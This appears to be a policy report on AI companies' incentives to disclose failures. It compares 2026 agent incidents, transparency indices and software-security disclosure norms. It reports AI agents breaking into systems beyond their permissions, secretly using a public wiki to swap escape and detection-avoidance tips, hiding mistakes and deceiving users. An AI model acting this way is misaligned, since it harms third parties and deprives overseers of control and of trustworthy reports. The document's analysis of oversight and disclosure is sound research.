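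Of the 2026 cases, this one comes closest to a penalty for transparency alone. The State Department had not processed the applications and the police had never seen the tip, so the incidents would probably have stayed unknown if Anthropic had said nothing. The company faced a public accusation of fraudulent use because it disclosed them. The penalty was small, however, because the White House imposed no fine and withdrew no product.

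### The autumn lawsuits and the European Commission

Eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI on 14 October. They allege that the company presented ChatGPT as safe, especially for children, although the chatbot encouraged delusions, gave dangerous medical advice and sometimes helped with suicide or violence, according to Tech Policy Press's *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*. Florida had sued the company in June and is also seeking an injunction. OpenAI says it has built strong protections for younger users.

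These cases give companies a reason to disclose more, because the states object to reassurances they consider false. Much of the alleged harm happened to users, who could complain about it whether or not OpenAI disclosed anything. Specific warnings in a system card might help a developer defend itself, if its advertising did not contradict them.

Public Citizen and other non-profits filed a suit on 12 November that could have the opposite effect. They want a San Francisco court to stop OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division from developing more advanced models. Claims Journal's *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* reports that the non-profits rely on California's laws against unfair business practices and cite company leaders' own warnings that AI could threaten humanity.

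Those warnings were public and voluntary, and the plaintiffs are using them to argue that the companies know their conduct is dangerous. If the argument succeeds, the companies' lawyers will have good reason to stop executives from speaking frankly about catastrophic risk. But an executive's general warning is different from a safety evaluation or an incident report. The suit targets five companies with very different records of publishing evaluations and incident reports, so a developer could not have counted on avoiding it by publishing a shorter system card.

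The European Commission plans to open formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI as early as December, according to a Reuters account of a Bloomberg report published on the 4th. Both companies had disclosed break-ins by their agents. The investigations would go further than the steps the EU's AI Office took after it judged OpenAI's report on Hugging Face insufficient.

In the EU, OpenAI has faced complaints about both its conduct and its candour, although some lawyers doubt that it had to report to the AI Office at all. Regulators have good reason to ask follow-up questions, since a company could otherwise file a vague report and claim to have cooperated. But if a voluntary report leads to a formal investigation and possible fines, while an unreported incident has no consequences unless someone discovers it, companies have less reason to report when they are unsure whether they must.

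### Do officials pursue these companies only for what their models did?

Defenders of the regulators can reply that these companies are in trouble because of the incidents, not because they disclosed them. OpenAI's agents broke into another company, and Claude models took real credentials and data. A firm whose employees had done the same could not expect the authorities to ignore their actions because it had confessed. Officials in Alabama, Washington and Brussels have all objected mainly to what happened or to how the companies handled it, and none is known to have argued that a developer should have kept quiet.

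The reply is right about the officials' motives, but whether a company was penalised for transparency depends on what would have happened if it had stayed silent. Hugging Face had already announced its breach, so OpenAI risked investigation whether or not it came forward. Two of Anthropic's victims had noticed nothing in July, and the Philadelphia police had noticed nothing by October. If Anthropic had done the same things and kept quiet, it would probably have heard from nobody.

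The reply also does not justify treating companies that report break-ins the same as companies that hide them. A regulator can hold a company responsible for a break-in and still impose a lighter penalty because it came forward, as Kaplow and Shavell recommend based on their model of self-reporting. In its October statement, the White House told companies what it would not tolerate but did not promise more lenient treatment to those that reported promptly.

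## What has happened to companies that published late, little or nothing?

Three companies that released models without a system card in 2025 drew criticism but suffered no visible loss. Companies have fared worse when incidents they had kept quiet about became known. OpenAI faced accusations of secrecy over a wiki that hardly anyone used, and Australia is planning a new AI regulator after learning of a breach almost three months late.

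Even so, these cases don't show that companies are penalised more for staying silent than for disclosing. Anthropic was also criticised after it came forward, and nobody can count the cases in which a company stayed silent and was never found out.

### Missing and late system cards

Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro on 25 March 2025 without publishing any safety results. Its head of product for Gemini said this was because the release was "experimental", according to a timeline in *Google DeepMind's Broken Promises* by PauseAI, a group that campaigns against the development of more powerful AI. Critics told Fortune (2025) that Google had broken promises it had made publicly to the US government and at an international summit.

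Google published a six-page model card in mid-April. Kevin Bankston, an AI governance expert, called its information on safety tests "meager". Google told Fortune that any suggestion it had gone back on its commitments was "inaccurate". On 28 April the company added that outside testers had taken part, but PauseAI notes that it didn't name them. By July the card was 17 pages long.

That August, 60 British lawmakers accused Google DeepMind of a breach of trust. The company told Fortune (2025) that it stood by its testing and reporting. No regulator fined Google or took the model off the market, and there is no public evidence that it lost customers over the missing card.

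OpenAI released GPT-4.1 in April 2025 and said it needed no system card because it was not a "frontier" model, Goldman reports. The following month the company opened the Safety Evaluations Hub, a web page about how it tests its models. In the cross-tests with Anthropic that summer, GPT-4.1 complied with dangerous requests more readily than o3. That is a reason to doubt the exemption, since a model can be less capable than its developer's best and still have worse safeguards.

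xAI released Grok 4 in July 2025, also without a card, and published one in August. Safety researchers at rival companies criticised the omission publicly. Within a week of the launch, the US Defense Department announced contracts worth up to $200 million each with xAI, Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. Four companies with very different publishing records got the same terms.

In 2025, companies seem to have been penalised less for withholding test results than for publishing them. Anthropic got alarming headlines after it published its blackmail result that May, while the companies that published nothing got complaints from specialists.

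SB 53 has since made it illegal for a large developer to release a new frontier model without publishing anything about catastrophic risk. The best-documented cases of companies saying nothing publicly in 2026 involve incidents rather than model releases.

### The German wiki

In May 2026, OpenAI agents working on timed web-research tasks found a way to edit DseWiki, a German-language programming wiki, even though OpenAI had let them read web pages but not post to them. The wiki had received about 20 edits in the previous decade, and its old software accepted edits through a type of request that normally only fetches a page.

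The agents turned the wiki into a message board, where they shared answers, ways to escape OpenAI's restrictions and tips for avoiding detection. Willison (2026), in *OpenAI’s rogue agents were caught communicating via public wikis*, and SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026) give most of the dates:

- **24 May:** Agents make their first successful posts on DseWiki.
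- **2 June:** A moderator notices them and begins deleting pages.
- **16 June:** Activity surges, with about 13,000 edits over the next week.
- **21 June:** Visitors from OpenAI's own network start browsing the site.
- **22 June:** The editing stops, apart from a brief flurry on 1–2 July.
- **Late August:** Outside researchers discover the posts.
- **4 September:** The researchers publish their report, and Reuters covers it.
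- **5 September:** OpenAI acknowledges the incident on X.

The visits suggest that some OpenAI staff knew by 21 June, 75 days before the public did. OpenAI hasn't said when it found out. In *OpenAI agents hijacked German website in previously undisclosed AI breakout this spring*, Seetharaman and Satter cite two people who said officials had known for weeks and kept it quiet while they dealt with the Hugging Face breach. Four people also said that investigators who wanted to look more widely had met resistance from colleagues, including legal advisers. OpenAI denied that its legal team had discouraged an investigation.

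OpenAI said it had classed the episode as misalignment, which it had usually treated as a research question and covered in publications such as system cards. It said it had handled the Hugging Face breach as a security incident because it compromised both companies' security. OpenAI added that the industry had no clear standard for reporting misalignment, and promised a framework within weeks.

In *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks*, The Next Web objects that OpenAI had signed the EU's code of practice, which does set reporting deadlines. But it concedes that a dormant wiki full of agents' posts doesn't fit neatly into any of the code's categories.

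The distinction explains why OpenAI didn't follow its security procedure, but it is a poor reason for saying nothing. A wiki owner who reads in a system card that agents sometimes break rules still doesn't know that they are doing so on his site. A public warning in June would also have let other websites check for similar traffic before the Hugging Face breach in July.

Google's label "experimental" and OpenAI's label "not frontier" worked much like "misalignment". In each case, the company put the matter in a category that it said didn't call for immediate publication.

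Officials mostly responded with criticism. The European Commission confirmed on 7 September that it had received a report from OpenAI about the wiki but wouldn't say when it arrived (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI’s AI agents secretly used a German wiki website*). The public therefore can't tell whether OpenAI told the regulator before the story broke. Brando Benifei, a member of the European Parliament, wanted the AI Office to get access to models and test them itself "rather than rely on corporate self-reporting" (Benton, 2026, *Rogue OpenAI agents hijacked a German wiki*).

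After the Hugging Face breach, US Representatives Pat Ryan and Greg Casar asked OpenAI whether it knew of any similar cases. Ryan says the company refused to answer. Once similar cases come to light, refusing to answer looks worse than not having volunteered the information.

The wiki also renewed doubts about how much OpenAI had disclosed about Hugging Face. Nolan reports that the company limited the outside review to roughly the week of the breach and gave the reviewers, from METR and Redwood Research, only a few days in its offices. The review left out a separate compromise of OpenAI's own systems. David Krueger, an AI researcher at the University of Montreal, told Nolan that such groups depend on the company's goodwill for access, which makes it harder for them to press for more.

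The agents did little measurable harm to the wiki because it was almost abandoned. Much of the damage to OpenAI's reputation came from its silence, which Nolan's headline mentions alongside the agents' behaviour. Willison couldn't see why OpenAI would try to cover up the incident when the evidence was on public websites.

The researchers found that evidence by searching for it after the Hugging Face breach. They asked Kimi K3, a Chinese AI model, what kinds of website would accept edits in this way, and its suggestions included old wikis. As such searches become easier, companies will find it harder to hide incidents that leave traces on other people's websites.

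### The Medicare portal

Another OpenAI agent, which the company was running internally without the usual safeguards, was researching medical spending. On 19 June, after failing to get non-public data from one health agency, it hacked into an Australian government portal for statistics on Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme, and retrieved both public and non-public data. OpenAI found no evidence that it had accessed patients' records or other personal information.

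Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs what happened next from documents tabled in parliament. OpenAI's security team had recorded the breach by 12 August, after a review of billions of past test and training runs. The company emailed Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, on 10 September, 83 days after the breach and at least 29 days after OpenAI learned of it.

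OpenAI sent the email to an inbox for security tips from the public, where nobody noticed it for almost 36 hours. The government caused further delays, and the prime minister's office did not hear about the breach until nine days after the email. In the meantime, officials worried that OpenAI would announce the breach before they were ready.

The prime minister, Anthony Albanese, made the breach public while at the United Nations in New York. Kobie's *Australian prime minister says it took ‘way too long’* (2026) reported that he complained OpenAI had taken "way too long" and told its chief executive, Sam Altman, he was disappointed. On 29 September, The Queenslander's *OpenAI apologises for Medicare hack, creates task force* (2026) reported that the company had apologised and would set up an Australian task force to prevent further attacks.

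The *Rapid Review into Australian Government arrangements for an AI‑driven cyber incident*, led by the Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet, calls the timing and method of OpenAI's first disclosure "inadequate" but its cooperation since then "constructive". It recommends that the government consider compulsory reporting of AI safety incidents, including misaligned behaviour, with deadlines. Such a rule could cover cases like the wiki, which most existing laws miss.

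On 10 November the government accepted all 18 of the review's recommendations. Stanciuc's *Australia plans AI safety regulator after OpenAI agent breach* (2026) reports that the government also plans to create an AI safety regulator and require AI companies to report hacks. Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026) adds that it is considering a "failure to prevent" offence. Such offences usually punish an organisation that lacked adequate measures to stop wrongdoing.

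These measures would apply to every AI company that operates in Australia, including those that report promptly. The Straits Times' *Australia steps up response to AI after OpenAI bot breaches health system* (2026) describes closer scrutiny of data-centre approvals, which would also apply to all of them. Much of the regulatory burden from OpenAI's delay may therefore fall on its competitors, which weakens its incentive to report sooner.

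The case also doesn't show that OpenAI would have been better off never sending the email. Services Australia hadn't noticed the breach in 83 days and might never have noticed it. The scandal started with OpenAI's disclosure, and the delay made it worse.

### Did the companies that came forward do better?

The table compares these two incidents with three that companies disclosed more promptly after discovering them.

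| Incident | When it happened | When the company knew | Who told the public | Main official response so far |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI, Hugging Face | 11–13 July | 20 July | Hugging Face on 16 July; OpenAI admitted responsibility on 21 July | Alabama subpoena; planned EU investigation |
| Anthropic, first three break-ins | Earliest about five months before discovery | July | Anthropic, 30 July | Call for congressional hearings; planned EU investigation |
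| Anthropic, visa forms and police tip | May to August | Late September for the police tip | Anthropic, 9 October | White House accusation of "fraudulent use" |
| OpenAI, German wiki | May to early July | Apparently by 21 June | Outside researchers and Reuters, 4 September | Criticism from legislators; questions from the European Commission |
| OpenAI, Medicare portal | 19 June | By 12 August | Australia's prime minister, late September | Government review; planned regulator and reporting duty |

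The Hugging Face breach led to more legal action than the wiki did. As well as the Alabama subpoena, The Next Web mentions a demand from 15 states that OpenAI preserve evidence and a reported investigation by California's attorney general. But agents taking control of a company's servers is much more serious than agents filling an old wiki with messages, so the difference is weak evidence of how candour affects legal action.

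Comparing incidents that did little harm is more useful, and in this comparison the more candid company got the harsher official response. Anthropic itself disclosed its stray visa applications and police tip, and the White House publicly accused it of fraudulent use of government systems. OpenAI said nothing publicly about the wiki until others exposed it, and faced criticism mainly from individual legislators.

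Comparing the visa applications (Anthropic) with the Medicare breach (OpenAI) gives the opposite result, since the company that took longer to report drew the stronger response. In both cases, the operators of a government system hadn't noticed anything wrong until the developer told the agency. OpenAI waited at least 29 days after learning of the breach to report it. Anthropic reported the police tip, which it disclosed with the visa forms, within about two weeks of finding it. OpenAI's case led to plans for new laws, while Anthropic's led to a stern statement.

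Neither comparison is fair. It is worse for an agent to hack a portal than to fill in a public form. The Australian and US governments also have different views on regulation, and the White House task force that criticised Anthropic didn't exist when the wiki story broke. With only five incidents and two companies, any of these differences could explain the results.

The companies are also hard to sort into candid and silent ones. OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face case while keeping quiet about the wiki, and it has since begun to publish such cases regularly. If it gains or loses customers, nobody can tell which of these decisions was responsible.

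A larger problem is that the comparison includes only the companies whose silence was exposed. In the worked example earlier, hiding a failure cost 50 on average but 250 when the failure surfaced. Disclosing it cost 100, so someone who looked only at the exposed cases would wrongly conclude that disclosure was the better choice. The known cases therefore probably make silence look more costly than it is.

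Outsiders have found more incidents that companies hadn't made public. Fortune (2026) reported that within days of the wiki report, independent researchers identified several more websites where agents that appeared to be OpenAI's had acted without permission. On 5 October the Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, announced that agents it linked to OpenAI had edited its wikis, attacked a note-taking tool and burdened its servers with millions of requests. Januschewsky (2026) stresses in *OpenAI-Agenten in Wikipedia* that Wikimedia discovered this itself.

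Some of these silences may not have been deliberate, because OpenAI may not have known what its agents had done. All of these incidents left traces on someone else's website, which made them the easiest kind to discover. If a developer ran a safety test, disliked the result and told nobody, outsiders would have no such traces to find.

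## What does the public record of AI failures show, and what does it miss?

AI companies as a group appear to publish less about how they build their models than they did in 2024, but OpenAI and Anthropic publish more about how their models misbehave. There is little direct evidence that penalties for transparency caused the decline. Companies also differ greatly in how openly they report failures, which is a bigger problem for anyone using the public record. Most of the publicly documented cases of misbehaving AI agents come from two companies, so the record is a better guide to which companies publish than to which companies' models are safe.

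### The fall in the transparency index

Researchers at Stanford and other universities have compiled the Foundation Model Transparency Index since 2023. The index consists of 100 yes-or-no questions about what a company discloses, from the sources of its training data to its policy on whistleblowers. For the 2025 edition, Wan and colleagues scored 13 companies. Seven submitted their own reports, and the researchers searched public documents for the other six. Two people scored each answer separately and agreed 89% of the time. Companies could then object or add information, which raised their scores by almost ten points on average.

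The average score in Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* fell from 58 out of 100 in 2024 to just over 40 in 2025, which is still four points higher than in 2023. IBM scored 95, the highest in the index's history. Google scored 41, OpenAI 35, and xAI and the image-generator company Midjourney 14 each.

Part of the fall comes from changes to the index itself. Only nine questions stayed the same, while 55 were new and the researchers reworked the rest, making some harder. For example, in 2024 a company could earn a point for a vague description of what its model could do, such as "text generation", but in 2025 it had to list the abilities it had specifically trained the model to have.

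The index also covered a different set of companies in 2025. Five from the 2024 edition dropped out, and Alibaba, DeepSeek, Midjourney and xAI joined. All four new companies scored in the bottom half. Without them the average would have been about 49, so adding them accounts for roughly half the fall.

A fairer comparison includes only companies in both editions. Amazon's score fell by 2 points, Anthropic's by 5, Google's by 6, OpenAI's by 14, Meta's by 29 and Mistral's by 37. The smallest falls may only reflect harder questions. Meta's fall is probably too large to be explained that way, and Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* (2025) notes that the company released no technical report for Llama 4. Mistral submitted a report for the index in 2024 but not in 2025, and companies that write their own reports tend to score higher.

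The index is also a poor measure of candour about failures, because only five of its 100 criteria are about risks, while 29 are about data or computing power. A developer could describe every incident in detail and still get a low score. Companies facing copyright lawsuits have a reason not to list their training data, whatever they think about publishing safety tests. OpenAI and Anthropic each met at most three of the 34 criteria on how companies build their models, but three of the five on risks.

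The answers on risk are slight evidence that incentives matter. Twelve of the 13 companies published tests of their models' abilities, but only four published risk results when they released the model. Wan and colleagues suggest that good ability scores help to sell a model, whereas risk results could encourage lawsuits. That is plausible, but some companies may have published no risk results because they ran no risk tests.

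Penalties are a weaker explanation for the change since 2024. Anthropic drew more hostile headlines than any other developer for its disclosures in May 2025, yet its score barely fell. Meta's score fell much further, and Meta had released Llama 4 the month before those headlines appeared.

Stanford HAI attributes the differences between companies more to their own priorities than to incentives across the industry. IBM's score supports this, because it shows that a company can answer almost every question and stay in business. But IBM sells mainly to other businesses, which often want this information before they buy, and its models rarely make alarming news. Openness may therefore do less harm to IBM than to OpenAI or Anthropic.

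### What newer scorecards measure

The Stanford team does not appear to have published a 2026 edition by early December. The most recent broad scorecard is the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), published in July. Seven outside experts graded nine companies on six subjects, including information sharing.

| Company | Grade for information sharing |
| --- | --- |
| Anthropic | B+ |
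| OpenAI | B− |
| Google DeepMind | B− |
| Meta | D+ |
| Z.ai | D |
| Alibaba Cloud | D |
| xAI | D |
| DeepSeek | D− |
| Mistral | D− |

These grades also cover much more than failures. Only one of the ten criteria is about reporting serious incidents. Another is whether the company has endorsed a call to prohibit developing superintelligence, which is a political position rather than a disclosure. The institute stopped collecting evidence on 3 June, before the Hugging Face breach and most of the other incidents of 2026 became public.

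Five of the nine companies answered the institute's survey. xAI failed to answer for the first time since the index began. The institute acknowledges that it often can't tell whether a company has poor safety practices or merely says little about them, and that it has to assume official reports are true.

One of its findings shows how a company can draw criticism by answering a scorecard's questions. OpenAI was the only developer to disclose when outside testing took place relative to its own use of a model, saying that outsiders had finished only "after some period of broad internal use". The institute therefore recommended that OpenAI assess the risks of internal use beforehand, but didn't recommend this to the companies that had disclosed nothing about the timing. OpenAI still came first for risk assessment overall, so its answer doesn't seem to have lowered its score much.

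Safety frameworks need a different kind of scrutiny, because companies can rewrite them. In *Silent Revision*, Zhu (2026) traced 710 commitments through successive versions of 12 developers' frameworks. For each important change, Zhu checked whether someone reading only the company's own account of the revision would have learned of it.

Companies failed to clearly identify 64% of the important changes, or 30% if changes they mentioned only in general terms are excluded. Three-quarters of the changes weakened or removed a commitment. Companies failed to clearly identify 70% of these, compared with 52% of the changes that strengthened a commitment.

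The gap suggests that companies prefer not to advertise a retreat, since mere carelessness should lead them to overlook both kinds of change equally often. But they may also just enjoy announcing improvements. A Claude model did the first round of classification, and no second person independently checked Zhu's judgements, so the exact percentages are less certain than the direction of the gap.

Companies also vary in how they document policy changes. Anthropic has published a marked-up copy showing every edit for each revision of its Responsible Scaling Policy since version 2.2. xAI published no account of any of its four revisions. However, Anthropic withdrew three earlier versions of a separate compliance document, so readers can see its list of changes to that document but can't check the list against the old text.

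California's SB 53 only partly deals with this, because it requires a company to justify a revision but not to list each change. Zhu argues that the law should also require the list, since a company can explain why it revised a policy without revealing everything it changed.

### Longer system cards and OpenAI's misalignment reports

Some system cards grew while the average transparency score was falling. Anthropic's are now more than 60% longer than the one for Claude 4, and they contain more accounts of real misbehaviour. *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, a catalogue of agent incidents, includes one case from the Claude Opus 4.6 card, seven from the Opus 4.7 card and 13 from the Mythos Preview card.

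This increase has several possible causes. The later models may have misbehaved more, perhaps because people gave them longer and harder tasks. Anthropic may have searched more thoroughly or described its findings in more detail. The catalogue includes only cases that a company described in enough detail to assess, so a card that mentioned a dozen failures in one vague sentence would add nothing to the count.

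A longer model card isn't always more informative. Position papers and indices often count what a document mentions, but *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (2026) also examines what the safety sections of cards for downloadable models contain. Many of these sections give only general warnings, such as that the model "may generate harmful content", and don't describe the tests or the failures observed. The amount of safety information in a card depends more on which company wrote it than on how popular the model is. Many cards also omit whether the developer trained the model on another model's output, so users can't tell where its behaviour came from.

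OpenAI has added a separate series of reports. The wiki story led it to promise a framework for disclosing misalignment. Eleven days after that promise, it presented the framework, along with six cases and a new process for reporting safety problems inside the company, according to *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents* (Fried and Sabin, 2026). In these cases, models hid mistakes and broke rules, according to *OpenAI Reveals 6 AI Misalignment Incidents* (Abdullahi, 2026).

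By 16 October OpenAI had published 19 cases, most of them from May or June. Forlini (2026) reported in *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* that the latest four involved financial, medical and government data. OpenAI rated two of them "critical" but discovered and disclosed them only months after they happened.

The timing suggests that the wiki report encouraged OpenAI to disclose such failures by showing that outsiders could find them. But OpenAI had also just searched its past test and training runs, so it had more to report. The cases may be concentrated in May and June because OpenAI searched those months most thoroughly.

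OpenAI still decides which cases to publish, when to publish them and how serious to call them. Before the framework appeared, Tyler Johnston, who founded the watchdog group the Midas Project, told Nolan that "voluntary disclosure has its limits". He wanted the law to cover such events at any company.

### Why a list of incidents cannot rank companies

*Documented AI Agent Incidents* contains 44 cases in which agents acted clearly against their users' intentions. Its compilers, who test AI companies' models, found 18 in their own tests. Two came from companies that shared them anonymously. The other 24 came from public documents, 21 from Anthropic's system cards and three from an OpenAI blog post.

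No other developer contributed a public case. These counts don't show that every other company's agents always behave, or that Claude misbehaves seven times as often as OpenAI's models. OpenAI later published 19 reports, mostly about cases that had happened months earlier. If all 19 were added to the list, and none was already there, OpenAI's total would rise from three to 22, passing the 21 from Anthropic's cards.

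An example with invented numbers shows how much a list of AI failures can mislead. Two companies each run agents that together carry out 10 million tasks a year per company.

| | Company A | Company B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Incidents that happen | 25 | 100 |
| Share the company finds | 80% | 20% |
| Incidents the company knows about | 20 | 20 |
| Share of those it publishes | 60% | 10% |
| Incidents on the public list | 12 | 2 |

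Company A has published 12 incidents and Company B has published two, so A looks six times as bad, although B's agents misbehave four times as often. Readers can't correct for this because they see only the published incidents, and can't tell whether B's two are all it ever had or 2% of them.

Forcing both companies to publish everything they know would not rank them correctly either. Each would report 20 incidents, so they would appear equally safe, and Company B would still benefit from not looking for incidents. To compare them, an outsider would need to search a random sample of both companies' records in the same way. In a million tasks from each, a perfect search would find two or three incidents at A and about ten at B.

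Companies can miss incidents even when they look for them. Anthropic's first search missed one of its four now-known break-ins, so it caught at most 75% of the total.

If customers or regulators treat the list as a ranking, they also give Company A a reason to publish less. Company A could cut its total from 12 to two by publishing only 10% of what it knows, as B does. The public would then have ten fewer accounts of how A's agents misbehave, even though the agents would misbehave as often as before.

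Counts over time have the same problem. Stanford HAI's *The 2026 AI Index Report* (2026) counts 362 reported AI incidents for 2025, a record. People used AI more that year and journalists paid it more attention, so the number of reports could have risen even if each use had become safer.

The agent list is still useful for learning what agents can do, because one case is enough to show that a behaviour is possible, however many others are missing. In 25 of the 44 cases the agent both exceeded its task and deceived someone, and in five it took steps that could have fooled a user who looked more closely.

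The list is weaker evidence of what agents can't do. No agent on it effectively disabled monitoring or erased the evidence, so its compilers conclude that routine monitoring could have caught every case. But an agent that successfully erased its traces would be the least likely to appear on such a list. The compilers themselves warn that companies may have missed or withheld much more severe incidents.

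The list also leaves out tests designed to provoke misbehaviour, such as the blackmail test of Claude Opus 4. Even the 18 cases from the compilers' own tests aren't representative, because the compilers found more than 100 solutions in which a model cheated and picked the ones that seemed most interesting after a quick review.

### Safety research that companies keep internal

Companies also hold back research on why models fail and how to prevent it. Calvin French-Owen, a former OpenAI employee, wrote in July 2025 that much of the company's safety work remained unpublished. The Financial Times reported in April 2025 that Google DeepMind had imposed a six-month embargo on "strategic" papers about generative AI and required researchers to convince several colleagues before publishing. Former staff told the newspaper that DeepMind had become wary of papers that might help competitors or make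 its Gemini models look worse than rivals.

A company may withhold safety findings because it worries about looking bad, and only that reason relates to a penalty for transparency. It may also want to protect trade secrets. A method that makes a model follow instructions more reliably makes it both safer and a better product, and publishing the method would give rivals the same improvement. Sandhaus and colleagues found in 2025 that companies developing self-driving cars kept crash data to themselves partly because they saw safety knowledge as a competitive advantage.

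Companies also withhold information because it could be misused, which is why they leave working jailbreaks out of their system cards. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) calls this the "transparency-security trade-off". But the risk of misuse is often a reason to leave out only the details. Eight of the 13 companies in the transparency index disclosed how they protect their models from theft. They included Anthropic and Google, which had cited security as a reason for withholding other information. Wan and colleagues thought companies could disclose this much about their protections with little or no loss of security.

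Companies probably often leave results unpublished because staff lack time. Researchers have to write up an experiment, check it and get it approved before publishing, and they may not bother if the result is minor or the next model is nearly ready. One company declined to take part in the transparency index because its team was too busy to prepare a report.

These motives are especially hard to separate when a company uses a model only internally. Developers increasingly use their best models to automate their own research, with little outside oversight. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) sets out what companies should disclose about a model's abilities, how staff use it, its safeguards and who is responsible for it. It also weighs the risks of disclosing each kind of information. The framework is meant for both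 public system cards and private reports to regulators.

What a company publishes and withholds can give some clue to its motives. If it is protecting trade secrets, we would expect it to withhold valuable methods whether or not the results are flattering. If it is worried about misuse, it can keep the attack secret and still publish how often the attack worked. A company that publishes good results and withholds bad ones from the same kind of test is more likely to be protecting its reputation.

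Outsiders can't apply this properly without seeing the unpublished results. The accounts from Google DeepMind's former staff are the most direct evidence that companies hold back research because it would look bad, but they cover only one company's policy in early 2025. They don't include how many papers the policy stopped, or how many of those were about safety.

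## How did software security get companies to admit flaws, and did it work?

Software companies now routinely publish security flaws in their own products, largely because outsiders find many of the flaws and will publish them after a deadline whether or not the company cooperates. The evidence suggests this gets flaws fixed faster. There is much less evidence that companies have become willing to disclose flaws that nobody else has found. Some legal penalties still discourage candour.

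### From secrecy to deadlines

In the early 1990s, someone who found a flaw usually told the vendor (the company that makes the software) or the CERT Coordination Center, a clearing house that the US government had funded since 1988. CERT generally said nothing in public until the vendor had a fix. Vendors had little reason to hurry, because their customers didn't know about the flaw.

Frustrated researchers turned to "full disclosure", publishing all the details of a flaw at once, often with working attack code. Their main outlet was Bugtraq, a mailing list founded in 1993. They argued that attackers often knew about the flaws already, that customers had a right to protect themselves, and that embarrassment would make vendors act. But full disclosure also helps attackers who didn't know about the flaws. In 2001 Scott Culp, who managed Microsoft's security response centre, called it "information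 anarchy".

Some vendors threatened researchers. In 2002 Hewlett-Packard warned a group called SnoSoft that it could face penalties under US copyright law, after a member posted code that exploited a flaw in one of the company's operating systems. Hewlett-Packard backed down within days. In 2005 Cisco sued Michael Lynn, a researcher who had shown a conference how to take control of Cisco routers. Lynn agreed not to discuss the flaw further, but the lawsuit drew far more attention to it than the talk would have.

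The two sides settled on a compromise. In 2000 CERT began publishing flaws 45 days after it received a report, even if the vendor had no fix. Microsoft had long asked for "responsible disclosure", a name that implied anyone who published sooner was irresponsible. In 2010 it switched to the term "coordinated vulnerability disclosure", which means reporting a flaw privately to those who can fix it and publishing it after a fix or a deadline. An international standard followed in 2014.

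The deadline is the main difference from the old secrecy. Without one, a vendor could ask for more time indefinitely.

### How a report proceeds

Google's Project Zero, a team founded in 2014, looks for flaws in widely used software, including Google's own and the software that runs phone chips.

1. On 1 March the researcher sends the vendor a private report, usually with code that demonstrates the flaw. The vendor now has 90 days to fix it.
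2. The vendor's engineers reproduce the flaw, confirm that it is real and work out which versions of the product have it.
3. By about 8 March, Project Zero publicly names the vendor and the product, and gives the date of the report and the deadline, 30 May. It gives no technical details.
4. The vendor obtains a CVE number, an entry in a public catalogue called Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures. This lets customers, researchers and security tools refer to the same flaw without confusion. Many large vendors can assign the numbers themselves.
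5. On 10 May the vendor releases a fix and an advisory, a short public notice that lists the affected versions, rates how serious the flaw is and tells customers how to get the fix.
6. On 9 June, 30 days after the fix, Project Zero publishes the technical details.

Google's Project Zero gives a vendor 90 days to fix a flaw it reports, and publishes the details if the vendor misses that deadline. A vendor that expects to finish within another 14 days can ask for a grace period. If attackers are already using the flaw, the vendor gets seven days instead of 90.

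Project Zero has changed these rules several times in response to complaints and experience. It added the grace period in 2015, after it had published flaws in Apple and Microsoft products that the companies hadn't fixed in time, according to MacRumors' *Google Relaxes Project Zero Bug Disclosure Policy* (2015). Microsoft had asked Project Zero to wait two more days before publishing one of the flaws, until a scheduled update. In 2021, Project Zero added the 30-day delay after a fix. The Record's *Google's Project Zero updates vulnerability disclosure rules to add patch cushion* (2021) explains that companies with complex networks can take days or weeks to install an update.

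The newest step is the early public notice, which Willis (2025) announced as a trial for Project Zero. Willis described a delay that the older rules did not address. A chip maker may fix its software promptly, but the phone's owner remains exposed until the phone maker includes the fix in an update. With the notice, phone makers know that a fix should be on its way and can ask the chip maker about it.

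Schneier (2025), in *Google Project Zero Changes Its Disclosure Policy*, had "mixed feelings" about the policy change. A notice that omits the flaw's severity could alarm customers unnecessarily, and Google competes with many of the companies it names. Willis accepted that some vendors would get unwelcome attention, but hoped the industry now agreed that the mere existence of flaws was "neither surprising nor alarming".

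Treating published flaws as routine may protect software vendors as much as any rule does. The CVE catalogue of publicly known software flaws gained more than 40,000 entries in 2024, and Microsoft publishes dozens of its own flaws on a fixed day each month. When every large vendor publishes flaws constantly, one more advisory is rarely news, whereas Anthropic's blackmail result stood out.

A deadline also reduces what a vendor can gain by staying silent. In the worked example earlier, a company voluntarily disclosed a known failure once the chance of exposure was above 0.4. When an outsider has found the flaw and set a date for publishing it, that chance is close to 1. The vendor can then only decide whether to have a fix ready when customers hear about the flaw.

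No such deadline applies to a flaw that the vendor's own staff discover. The vendor can fix it in a routine update and never mention it, which security researchers call "silent patching". Customers who don't know that an update closes a security hole may put off installing it, while attackers can compare the old and new versions to work out what changed.

### Do investors punish vendors for flaws?

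*An Empirical Analysis of the Impact of Software Vulnerability Announcements on Firm Stock Price* (Telang and Wattal, 2007) covers 147 announcements, made between 1999 and 2004, of flaws in 18 vendors' products. After an announcement, the vendor's share price was on average about 0.6% lower than the wider market's movements would have predicted. The drop was larger if the flaw was severe, the vendor was small or had strong competitors, or there was no fix at the time of the announcement.

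The last result gives vendors a financial reason to cooperate with researchers, because a coordinated announcement normally comes with a fix. The average loss is harder to interpret because it includes the cost of the flaw itself as well as any penalty for transparency. Telang and Wattal also took announcements from major newspapers as well as industry sources. Newspapers tend to cover the most serious flaws, so an ordinary advisory probably costs a vendor much less.

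An earlier version of the study, from 2005, also found that investors didn't punish a vendor more when a third party had discovered the flaw than when the vendor had. Vendors therefore got no visible reward from investors for finding their own flaws, but they don't seem to have suffered an additional loss for it either.

### Does disclosure speed up fixes?

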